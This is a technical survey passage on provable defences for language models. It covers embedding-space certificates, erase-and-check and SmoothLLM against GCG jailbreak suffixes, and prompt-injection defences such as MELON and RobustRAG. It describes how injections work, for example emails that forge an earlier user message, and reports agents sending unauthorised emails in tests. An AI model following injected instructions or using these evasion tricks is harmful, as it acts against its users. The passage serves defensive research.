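Another approach is to measure the distance between sentences' embeddings instead of between the texts themselves. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a sentence, and developers train embedding models to produce similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. If every paraphrase of a sentence had an embedding close to the original's, an ordinary Gaussian certificate in embedding space would cover them all.

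Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, built a classifier on this idea and called it CISS. An encoder s turns the text x into a vector s(x). The system applies Gaussian smoothing to that vector instead of to pixels, so the label cannot change for any vector within σΦ⁻¹(p_A) of s(x). The proof then needs one more fact, which has no counterpart for images. Let R̂ be a number such that

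‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ ≤ R̂ for every allowed text x′.

The label is safe from all allowed changes if

R̂ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Zhao and colleagues used σ = 1. With that value and p_A = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 2.33. The certificate holds if every allowed text is within 2.33 of the original, and fails if R̂ is 2.4.

Zhao and colleagues can compute R̂ when the allowed changes are substitutions from a fixed list. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for each number in s(x), and R̂ is the distance from s(x) to the farthest corner of the resulting box. They use a shallow encoder to keep these limits tight, and apply the much deeper BERT model after the noise, where smoothing needs no such limits. During training, a penalty applies whenever R̂ comes too close to the certified radius or exceeds it, which pushes the encoder to place the substitutes close together.

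The results against word substitutions are good. CISS certified 90.6% of Yelp reviews and 76.5% of IMDB reviews as positive or negative, with 99.9% confidence for each review. SAFER, Ye and colleagues' method, certified 80.6% and 69.2% when rerun with the same lists of substitutes. Ye and colleagues had reported 87.4% on IMDB with a different list. Much of the drop to 69.2% probably comes from Zhao and colleagues' list, which they describe as more complicated, though the two experiments may differ in other ways. Even for single words, then, the certified percentage depends heavily on which words the researchers treat as synonyms.

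The theorem still holds for paraphrases, but nobody can supply R̂ for them. Interval arithmetic requires a list of what may appear at each position, and a paraphrase can have different positions. Zhao and colleagues define the allowed texts as those that a human reader would give the same label, which would include paraphrases, but they compute R̂ only for the substitution lists. Calling CISS certified against paraphrase would require assuming that the encoder maps every paraphrase to within a known distance of the original text's encoding, which is close to assuming the robustness that the certificate is supposed to prove.

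The CISS paper also reports results against an attack that paraphrased each review by changing its grammatical structure and substituting words. CISS scored 80.7% on Yelp and 74.4% on IMDB, compared with 67.1% and 66.4% for SAFER. This suggests that smoothing in the embedding space helps with changes the proof does not cover, but the result applies only to the rewrites that one attack produced.

### Boxes around embedded sentences

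Casadio and colleagues choose a region of the embedding space and prove that the classifier gives one label throughout it, rather than working out how far paraphrases can move a sentence's embedding. Their classifiers are tiny networks that take as input 30 numbers computed from a sentence embedding, which makes them small enough for methods that analyze a network's internals.

The simplest region is a cube of fixed size around each embedded training sentence. To build their preferred region, they alter a sentence in several ways, embed all the versions, rotate the axes so that a box will fit tightly, and take the smallest box that contains them. The alterations include typing errors and deleted, repeated or reordered words. For the medical questions, they also used Polyjuice, a program built on the language model GPT-2 that rewrites whole sentences.

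To see what the regions contain, Casadio and colleagues created many new altered sentences and counted how many fell inside at least one region. The table shows the result alongside the share of regions in which the verification program ERAN proved that the label stays constant, before any special training.

| Region | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: new sentences inside |
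|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes (0.005 each way) | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Larger cubes (0.05 each way) | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around altered sentences | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

Proofs for the small cubes succeed because the cubes cover almost nothing. For the medical questions, they contained 10 of 11,209 new sentences. The boxes do better than the larger cubes in both coverage and the share proved, which suggests that shaping a region around real sentences helps. Training the classifier on the worst points in each box and verifying it with Marabou, a more exact program, raised the proved share to 45% for the robot questions and 82% for the medical ones.

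The percentages of new sentences that fall inside the boxes are less encouraging than they look. They count every box, including those for which the proof failed, so the share inside a verified box must be smaller if some sentences fall only in unproved boxes. The new sentences were also made from the same originals as the boxes, by similar random alterations. For the robot questions, these alterations changed only letters and words, so the 47.7% does not measure how many paraphrases fall inside. The medical collection included Polyjuice rewrites, and fewer than three in ten of its new sentences fell inside.

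Such a proof is valuable for sentences that nobody has seen yet, since the system can run the classifier on any sentence that has already arrived and see the label. But nobody knows in advance whether an unseen sentence will fall inside a box. Embedding models turn sentences into numbers, and there is no reliable way to turn a box of numbers back into the sentences it contains. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

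### Sentences that do not belong in the box

A box can also contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. Casadio and colleagues used the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One output was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which omits the question of whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences fall in a verified box, the classifier provably gives them the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

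They propose to report, alongside the proof, an embedding error, which is the percentage of regions that contain at least one known sentence of the wrong class. This check is useful, but it depends on which sentences the tester included, so an error of zero would not show that the regions contain no sentences of the wrong class.

Wrong meanings can get into the boxes when the program that generates the paraphrases makes a mistake, as Vicuna did here. The annotators judged that 70% to 78% of its rewrites of robot questions and 74% to 88% of its rewrites of medical questions kept their label. They marked 20% to 24% of the robot rewrites as definitely wrong, but were unsure about most of the remaining medical ones. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 rewrites per dataset, but an error rate near one in five would put many wrong sentences into the boxes.

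Training on such boxes appears to make a classifier too invariant, like the image models that Tramèr and colleagues studied. With the largest embedding model tested, the trained classifier caught 99.8% of the robot questions, up from 87.3%, but only 60.2% of the questions it flagged were robot questions, down from 96.7%. With a much smaller embedding model, that share fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. The large model's boxes had far greater volume, which may explain the larger drop.

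How much this matters depends on what the label is used for. Casadio and colleagues intend their classifiers as filters that catch a sensitive kind of question, so a sentence wrongly included in the box leads to an unnecessary refusal. If the verified label were "safe to act on", the same mistake would certify a dangerous request as safe and let it through.

### Why rotation and lighting are easier

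A successful proof about meaning needs an exactly defined set of changes and a way to check that those changes preserve meaning. Image rotation meets both requirements. Rotating a photograph of a stop sign by 20 degrees changes nearly every pixel, so it is a huge change by the usual pixel distance, but one number, the angle, describes it completely. The perturbation set "this picture, rotated by up to 30 degrees either way" is therefore exactly defined, and a person can check by eye that the sign is still a stop sign throughout.

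Brightness is the simplest case. Suppose the defender adds a random amount of brightness, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to the whole picture. If an attacker has already brightened the picture by b, the total change in brightness has mean b instead of 0. As long as no pixels reach pure white or black, the one-dimensional calculation from Gaussian smoothing still applies, and the label is safe for every b below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), regardless of the number of pixels.

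Rotation is harder because a computer has to estimate values at points between the original pixels, so two small turns do not give exactly the same picture as one larger turn. TSS, a 2021 method from Linyi Li and colleagues, handles this by testing many closely spaced angles and bounding how much the picture can change between them. It certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet photographs for all rotations up to 30 degrees either way. DeepG, a 2019 method from Mislav Balunović and colleagues, instead computes upper and lower limits for each pixel as the angle varies and feeds them into bound propagation.

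Both methods rely on a known formula that produces every member of the set from a few numbers, and paraphrase has no such formula. For example, changing a number gradually can't turn "pay this bill" into "settle the attached invoice" while keeping the meaning the same at every step.

### Learning the set from examples

Where no formula exists, a model can try to learn one. In 2020 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained a generator on pairs of pictures, such as the same room lit from different directions. The generator takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, and it produces an altered picture G(x, z). The perturbation set is then

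S(x) = { G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

This set has an exact definition even though the generator is a neural network, because z ranges over an ordinary ball. Wong and Kolter could therefore use randomized smoothing with noise on z instead of the pixels, and obtain certificates against changes in lighting. They also tested the set by checking whether the generator could come close to real altered pictures it had not seen in training.

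The same construction for text would use a paraphrasing model as G. The certificate would then cover everything the model can write for values of z inside the ball. Text adds a difficulty that lighting doesn't have, because a slight change in z could make the model insert or drop a "not". The set might then contain both paraphrases of the original sentence and its opposite, and the proof would treat them alike.

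An obvious objection is that a proof of this kind only replaces one claim nobody can prove, that the classifier handles all paraphrases, with another, that the generator produces all paraphrases and nothing else. The objection applies equally to CISS, with its assumed distance, and to the boxes of Casadio and colleagues. It also applies to synonym lists, though a person can read through a list of eight synonyms and remove the bad ones.

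Defenders of learned sets can reply that people can now measure the unproved step. If a tester collects 1,000 independent paraphrases from a fixed source and finds all of them inside the set, the tester can be 99% confident that at least 99.5% of the paraphrases from that source lie inside it. Annotators can also estimate how many members of the set have the wrong meaning. Such measurements are more informative than a bare assumption. Without the ones by Casadio and colleagues, the small cubes would have looked like the best result.

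The reply is convincing when the paraphrases come from people who aren't trying to defeat the system. For example, members of the public ask a chatbot whether it is a robot in many different ways, and a representative sample of their questions would show how often the proof applies. An attacker, however, can search for a paraphrase outside the set, even if only one in 200 lies there. At the coverage measured for the medical questions, the attacker's first attempt would probably be outside the set. A sentence outside the set may still get the right label, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

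Measuring also requires judging whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. Casadio and colleagues tried an automatic test that keeps a rewrite if its embedding points in nearly the same direction as the original's. For the Vicuna rewrites of robot questions, it kept 67% with one embedding model and 82% with another. For the medical questions it kept more than 90%, while the annotators gave one of the top two similarity marks to only 70% to 74% of the rewrites they saw. If a learned set passes a test like this, the result mainly shows that one model's measure of similar meaning matches another's.

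## Certificates against inserted text, from adversarial suffixes to prompt injection

Robustness is much easier to prove against an attacker who only adds text than against one who paraphrases, because the original words stay in place. Automated attacks of this kind appeared in 2023 with GCG, a search program by Andy Zou and colleagues. It tries strings of odd-looking tokens at the end of a harmful request until a model that would normally refuse complies. Such an input is called a jailbreak.

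### Deleting what an attacker may have added

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, defend against added text with a procedure called erase-and-check. It needs a safety filter, which labels text harmful or safe, and a limit d on the number of added tokens. The procedure runs the filter on the whole input and on every text that remains after deleting one possible addition of up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these texts, the procedure flags the input.

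Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to it. The proof takes three lines:

1. The procedure tries every possible deletion, so one of them removes exactly the added tokens.
2. The remainder is then P, which the filter flags.
3. One flagged text is enough, so the procedure flags the attacked input.

The proof does not depend on how the filter performs on attacked text, so the certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests and can be measured without running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues found a rate of 92% on 520 requests from AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained for the task, the rate was 100% on 120 requests kept out of training. (With zero misses in 120, the true miss rate could still be nearly 4%, at 99% confidence.) Without the procedure,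 GCG needed only 12 added tokens to cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

The certified rate also stays the same however large d is, whereas the masking certificates for short requests stopped holding after about two tokens. Masking has to allow for an attacker who destroys part of the request. Here the whole request is still present, and a single alarm is enough, rather than a share of votes. A larger d does require more checks, and the number depends on where the attacker may add text. For an input of n tokens, there are d + 1 texts to check if the added tokens come at the end, and nd − d(d − 1)/2 + 1 if they form one block anywhere. If they may be scattered, the number is the sum of C(n, i) for i from 0 to d.

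| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Texts to check for a 100-token input |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Allowing two separate blocks of up to 20 tokens already raises the number above a million.

More checks also give the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000, independently each time, a harmless request would trigger an alarm 2% of the time with 21 checks and 84% with 1,811. Real errors overlap because the remainders of one request resemble each other, but Llama 2 still wrongly flagged 3% of harmless requests when the procedure allowed for suffixes of up to 20 tokens. For blocks, Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens because the procedure had become too inaccurate and slow.

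DistilBERT did better, probably because its training data included harmless requests with pieces missing. It passed 98.3% of harmless requests with blocks of up to 30 tokens, taking 0.3 seconds for each. With scattered tokens it passed 99.2%, but the time per request rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. These results come from small models from 2023. ChatGPT also generated all the harmless requests, so a classifier might partly have learned to recognize which collection a request came from.

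Kumar and colleagues also tried a faster version that checks a random 30% of the remainders. It caught more than 90% of GCG's suffix attacks, although a random 30% would usually leave out the one remainder that matches the original request. The filter evidently flagged many requests that still had a few stray tokens attached. This version has no certificate, and the full version's certificate does not hold if the attacker adds more than d tokens or changes a word of the request itself.

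### What SmoothLLM assumes about attacks

A defender can also try to disrupt the added text instead of looking for it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *SMOOTHLLM* that GCG's suffixes usually stop working when someone changes a few of their characters. Their defence makes N copies of the input, changes a random q% of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judging program decides which responses are jailbreaks, and the system takes a majority vote and returns one of the responses from the majority.

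The guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if it fails exactly when k or more of its characters differ from the original. The probability r that one altered copy is harmless is then the probability that at least k of the random changes alter the suffix, which is a matter of counting. The probability that the vote comes out safe is

Σ C(N, t) r^t (1 − r)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

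If a 240-character input ends in a 100-character suffix and the defense changes 24 characters in each copy, about ten of the changes land in the suffix on average. At least six land there in 98% of copies. If the suffix is 6-unstable, using ten copies brings the chance of a jailbreak below one in ten million.

That number describes the defender's random choices. Nobody has shown that every suffix, or any particular future one, is 6-unstable, so the result is a proof about attacks that are already known to be fragile. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They found that attack success declined gradually as they changed more characters, without dropping to zero at any k. For GCG against Llama 2 with scattered changes, they fitted the curve

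success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore replace "fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε". On this curve, six changes bring the attack's success rate below 5%, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. In the example above, r is then at least 0.93, and ten copies reduce the chance of a jailbreak to about one in 50,000.

The weaker assumption is closer to the data, but the new figure seems too optimistic. The formula requires ε to hold for each suffix separately, while the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose one attack in 20 survives any random change and the other 19 always fail. The average success rate is 5%, as before, but voting can't stop the attack that survives, so 5% of attacks succeed however many copies the system makes. The curve levels off at 1.3%, or at 4.3% when the changes fall in one continuous patch. A minority of attacks that survive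 any change could explain this, but so could mistakes by the judging program. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

In the tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. It also helped, though unevenly, against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. PAIR's success fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. The theorem doesn't apply to PAIR because fluent prose has no fragile suffix. An attack adapted to SmoothLLM did no better than the ordinary one. The later white-box attack by Chen and colleagues did much better. Models under SmoothLLM refused only 62% to 68% of harmful requests, so less fragile suffixes exist. The random changes also reduced ordinary ability somewhat. Altering 5% of characters lowered Llama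 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### When an infinite radius is a bad sign

Chen and colleagues obtained certificates for a suffix setting without assuming that attacks are fragile. They left the first ten tokens of each harmful request unchanged, added padding at the end, and applied masking or random replacement to everything after the tenth token. With Llama-3-8B as the detector and a noise rate of β = 0.25, the average certified radius was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for replacement. These radii count tokens changed within the noisy region, so they do not mean that an attacker may append any six tokens to a text of unknown length.

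The radii are larger than the two tokens certified for whole requests because the detector always receives the opening words, so it can work under heavier noise. The masking formula from the section on changed tokens also caps the radius at each noise rate, given the low alarm threshold of about one in 22,000.

| Noise rate β | Ceiling from the masking formula | Masking, average radius | Replacement, average radius |
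|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 6.57 | 6.41 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 12.35 | 11.47 |
| 1 | none | infinite | infinite |

At β = 1 the noise hides everything after the tenth token, so the detector classifies a request by its first ten tokens alone. The infinite radius is mathematically correct, but it holds only because later text never reaches the detector. Chen and colleagues give the example of a harmful request followed by "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous". The complete text is arguably harmless, but the detector still flags it.

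Erase-and-check has the same fault at a finite length. Suppose the filter flags "How do I kill my neighbour?" Inserting "'s weeds" turns this into a gardening question, "How do I kill my neighbour's weeds?" If d is large enough to cover the insertion, the certificate proves that the procedure will flag the gardening question too. A better filter can't prevent this false alarm, because it follows from correctly flagging the shorter question. Such cases were rare among the harmless requests tested, where the pass rates were 98%, but they are certain to exist.

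### From suffixes to injected instructions

In prompt injection, the inserted text is the harmful part. Deleting it from a bill leaves harmless text that the filter passes. The three-line proof does not apply here because it relies on the filter flagging the text that remains.

One could reverse the method and run the filter on every short passage of the bill separately. If the filter flags an instruction on its own, no surrounding text can then hide it. A 300-token bill with instructions of up to 100 tokens would need about 25,000 checks, which is a lot of computation but possible. The guarantee would still apply only to instructions that the filter recognises out of context, so an attacker could evade it by choosing an instruction that the filter misses.

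The attacker has much more freedom here than with a 20-token suffix. In one standard attack from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, the attacker puts about 70 words of ordinary English inside the bill that the agent has to read for its task. Posing as the user, the attacker names both the user and the model, asks for a bank transfer "first", and promises that the agent can return to its task afterwards. Random character changes do little to disrupt fluent text like this, and a certificate for up to 20 added tokens would not cover it.

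A shorter attack could look like any other line on a bill. Honest suppliers also write "Please pay the amount to the following account", so a filter that flagged it would flag nearly every bill. Whether the line is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted. Commands pose the same difficulty. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a conference talk in which the security researcher Ariel Fogel described attacks made easier by lists of approved commands, because the attacker needed only commands already on the list.

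### When an honest message and an attack look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed policy can stop every prompt injection without also blocking some legitimate actions. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what authority it moves. They ask the same questions about an agent's actions and describe prompt injection as supplying a false answer to one of them. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the request if the approval is real, so a policy of ignoring all such claims would block some legitimate refunds.

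An attacker can also try to influence the agent's judgement without changing these facts. An email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting, saying that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If this is true, confirming the meeting serves the user.

The formal version of the argument compares two situations. In one, an action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has arranged for the agent to see exactly the same things, and the action is wrong. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on what it sees. Since it sees the same in both cases,

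(chance of carrying out the attack) + (chance of blocking the legitimate action) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two error rates is therefore one half or more. For the bill-paying agent, the pair could be a bill from a supplier who has changed banks and a bill on which a thief has replaced the account number. If the two bills are identical, a certificate that covers one also covers the other, and the payment is the same in both cases.

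The algebra is correct and simple, so the argument depends on whether such pairs exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not prove they do, and that the answer varies with what the agent can verify. The theorem also doesn't give the agent's error rate. If one such bill in 10,000 is forged, an agent that pays them all is nearly always right, though thieves may send more forgeries once they learn that it does.

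Their experiments show that agents handle false claims of authority badly. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one version the clause claims that somebody has already authorised the assistant to reply, and in the other it is neutral. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing. When the user had asked only for a summary or a similar reading task, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly sent a reply to 54% of the emails that claimed authority. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, did so for 88%.

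In another test, a language model rewrote the attack emails over up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts per scenario. The rewritten emails got an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the email. The best of the rewritten emails also worked on other models, 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

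These results are serious, but they don't show that the problem is unavoidable. Software could look for the quoted message in the user's sent mail, and a missing message would expose the forgery. The strongest reply to the argument is that the theorem applies only when the agent sees the same thing in both situations, and a reliable check makes them look different. For a changed account number, the check could be a call to the supplier on a number already on file, or a question to the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that verification can remove the ambiguity in a given case, but they argue that attackers can invent endless contexts while each check covers only some of them, so an agent working entirely alone will always face the trade-off.

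Their answer is convincing for an assistant with broad duties, which may have to judge any claim in an email. It is weaker for a narrow set of dangerous actions. The theorem takes as given a norm that decides which actions are appropriate, and an agent's owner can often choose one that a program can check. Under the rule "pay only accounts on my list", the bill with a new account number is no longer ambiguous, because the agent should refuse it whoever wrote it. The honest supplier who has changed banks then has to wait until the owner updates the list, a delay the owner accepted in advance in exchange for a provable property. The rule still wouldn't catch an inflated bill from a supplier on the list.

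Another experiment gives some support for stating rules explicitly. In an email, an internal colleague requested a task the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised. Out of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65, GPT-5.4 in 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six. When the user added that all external messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never sent it, but GPT-5.2 still did in 12% of scenarios, so a written rule alone may not stop a model.

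### What MELON proves

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents what its title calls a provable defence against indirect prompt injection. It is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the agent twice. The second, masked run gets the same tool returns, but a neutral prompt replaces the user's request and asks the agent to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it. If a tool call proposed in the ordinary run closely resembles one from the masked run, MELON stops the call before it takes effect.

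On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, this method reduced the success rate of the strongest of four attacks from 51% to 0.95%. Without an attack, the agent completed 68% of its tasks, down from 80%. With a variant that also repeats the user's request after each tool return, the agent completed 76%, and the same attack succeeded 1.27% of the time. Both versions roughly double the number of model calls.

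The proof concerns a larger system with n different neutral prompts. Each one produces a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ be the expected score for an attack. If μ is greater than θ, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random numbers, gives

Pr[the system misses the attack] ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

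With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is exp(−8), or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. (Zhu and colleagues print 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which appears to be a slip.)

The inequality is sound, but it assumes what a security guarantee would have to prove. The condition μ > θ means that the detector already catches the attack on average, and an attacker can look for an attack that it doesn't catch. If an attack has an expected score of 0.3, the same inequality shows that the chance of catching it with 100 prompts is at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, and adding prompts makes a miss more likely.

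Such attacks are easy to imagine because MELON compares only tool calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that it missed across three models. In 48 of them, the agent carried out the attack through its written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. In ten others, the ordinary run reused information already in the tool returns, while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls did not match.

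The bound also requires the scores to be independent. A defender could arrange this by drawing the neutral prompts at random from a large pool, and the bound would then hold for any one attack whose average score over the pool exceeds θ. Scores from a fixed set of prompts, given to the same model with the same document, are not independent in this way, and all the prompts may fail together. The main experiments used only one neutral prompt. For n = 1 and the same example values, the bound on the chance of a miss is 92%, which guarantees almost nothing. The evidence for MELON is therefore its test results against four known attacks. The theorem describes how averaging would improve a detector that already works, and it involves no perturbation set.

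MELON also raises a false alarm on the task of paying "bill-december-2023.txt". The bill is genuine and contains an instruction to transfer money to a stated account. The agent makes that transfer in the ordinary run because the user asked it to pay, and in the masked run because of the instruction in the bill. The two calls match, so MELON blocks the payment. False alarms of this kind occurred in nine of 97 tasks without an attack when the agent used GPT-4o, always where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in outside material.

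Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real security risks. Their argument is reasonable for the bill, since a forged account number would produce the same matching calls as a genuine one. The genuine and forged bills are the pair of situations in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, and MELON blocks both payments. To pay the genuine bill and refuse the forged one, the system would need to check the account number against a source that the attacker cannot write to.

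## Certificates that count corrupted sources

If several sources report the same fact, a defender can prove robustness without measuring how much an attacker changed any text. The threat model limits how many sources the attacker controls. The attacker may write anything in up to k of N documents, including paraphrases, lies and injected instructions. The perturbation set contains every collection that differs from the honest one in at most k documents. Defining this set does not require a synonym list, an edit distance or a judgement about whether two texts mean the same thing. But the defender needs enough sources that the attacker does not control.

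### Answering from each passage alone

Many search assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches the passages most relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. If all the passages go into one prompt, a single bad one can determine the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that a bad passage can corrupt only one of the answers being combined.

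The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system can take a vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and the attacker inserts one, which pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage off the list. The other nine produce the same answers as before, because the model never reads them alongside the attacker's text. If six of the nine give Everest and three give K2, the attacker can raise K2 only to four. In general, if the attacker inserts k of the N retrieved passages, the leading answer is safe when it is ahead by more than k votes among the remaining N − k honest passages.

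Free text needs another step because "Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops those that appear in too few answers. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. Suppose a keyword must appear in at least two answers and one passage is corrupted. Keywords found in two or more answers from clean passages are always kept. A keyword found in only one of those answers is kept only if the attacker repeats it, and a keyword found in none of them, such as "Fuji", is always dropped. The attacker can only choose which of the keywords found in one clean answer are kept. The certification program generates the final answer for every such choice and records the worst one, but if there are more than 15 of these keywords, it stops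 without certifying the answer.

Another version, meant for longer answers, adds up the next-token probabilities that the model computes from each passage. A bad passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so k bad passages can't overturn a lead of more than k.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with two small models and ten passages per question, one of them corrupted. On multiple-choice questions, 69% to 71% of answers were provably correct, compared with 78% to 81% correct without an attack. On two sets of short-answer questions, 26% to 38% of answers were provably correct, compared with 53% to 71% correct without an attack. The provably correct share fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupted.

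Actual attacks did less damage than the proof allows for. In one test of injected instructions, the keyword version answered 72% of questions correctly, while an undefended system answered 5%. The certified minimum accuracy for the same model and questions was 38%, so the worst-case accuracy is between 38% and 72%.

These certificates measure a system's robustness on a test set. The certification program needs clean passages and the correct answer, so someone who asks a live question does not learn whether the reply is certified. RobustRAG also suits only questions that a single passage can answer, because the model never combines facts from different passages.

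### Finding the largest consistent group

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead of reducing them to keywords. The model again answers from each document separately. A second model then checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the system looks for the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one the search engine ranked higher, because the top positions are harder for attackers to reach. Finally, the first model reads the chosen documents together.

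The proof for a perfect judge assumes that honest documents never contradict each other and that a bad document always contradicts every honest one. Any group that includes a bad document then has no honest members, so it has at most k members. The honest documents form a group of N − k, which is the largest whenever k is less than half of N.

Real judges make mistakes, but Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing any bad document shrinks towards zero as N grows if at most a fifth of the documents are bad and the judge's error rates are low enough. The proof requires the judge's rate of false contradictions between honest documents to be below 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest documents. That limit is about 6% for eight honest documents and 1.25% for forty. Their judge was wrong on about 9% of a standard test and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. These tests measure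 slightly different errors, but they give little reason to think that the conditions hold. An attacker could also search for a document that the judge misreads. RobustRAG's proof doesn't have this weakness because RobustRAG doesn't use a judge to choose among answers.

ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG in ordinary tests. With GPT-4o-mini and an injected instruction in the last of ten documents, it answered 76% of current-affairs questions correctly, against 70% for RobustRAG and 64% for an undefended system. The difference was larger for short biographies, where a grading model gave average scores out of 100 of 79 for ReliabilityRAG, 61 for RobustRAG and 10 for the undefended system.

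Two newer methods also count bad passages but prove less about the answer. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far the bad passages can move the embedding of the selected text, which doesn't rule out a wrong answer. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every bad document, but only if honest documents are in the majority and the bad ones lie far enough from them in a model's internal representation. Both guarantees use distances between texts, which certificates based only on counting sources don't need.

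### Copies are not witnesses

A certificate that holds only up to a set number of bad passages gives little protection if one attacker can publish ten of them. Honest sources can also be fewer than they appear, as when ten newspapers print the same agency report. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on agents with long-term memory, calls the mistake of treating such copies as agreement "false corroboration". It counts two records as independent only if tracing both back to their origins finds no shared source.

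Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, count control domains instead of documents. A control domain is a party or system that an attacker would have to compromise separately, such as a bank or the buyer's own records. Each piece of evidence i has a dependency set D_i, which contains every domain whose compromise would be enough to remove that evidence. The number of independent witnesses is then

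m = the size of the smallest set of domains that includes at least one member of every D_i.

Mathematicians call such a set a minimum hitting set. Suppose the United Nations puts a company on its sanctions list and countries A and B copy the entry. The dependency sets are {UN}, {A, UN} and {B, UN}. Compromising the UN's list removes all three entries, so m is 1. If country C lists the company after its own investigation, this adds the set {C} and raises m to 2. The fact that the company is under sanctions then survives the compromise of any one domain, and in general a fact survives the compromise of any m − 1 domains.

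Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, but real cases are small enough to solve exactly. Errors in the dependency sets matter more, because a missing link makes two sources look independent when they are not. Pandey and colleagues recommend putting all sources of unknown origin into one domain, so that missing information lowers the count.

Each domain also gets only one vote on each value, however many records it issues. This limit is needed even when copies are traced to their originals, because a hacked domain can issue two different originals. Pandey and colleagues simulated a vote with two domains, one of them hacked. When each original counted as a vote, the hacked domain could certify a false value by issuing two records. The definition in *Stored Is Not Supported* seems vulnerable to the same attack, unless the policy for accepting sources prevents it.

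### When the evidence allows only one action

Pandey and colleagues use these counts to decide when an agent may act. Suppose the attacker controls at most k domains. An action is feasible if it fits the user's request and k or fewer dishonest domains could account for all the evidence against it. Their main theorem is that a system can safely execute an action only when that action is the single feasible one.

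If two actions are feasible, the same evidence could come from two situations, each with a different right action and a different set of at most k dishonest domains. Any action the system takes is wrong in at least one of them, so a safe system has to abstain. If only one action is feasible, it must be the right one, because the right action is always feasible, since the domains the attacker controls account for all the evidence against it.

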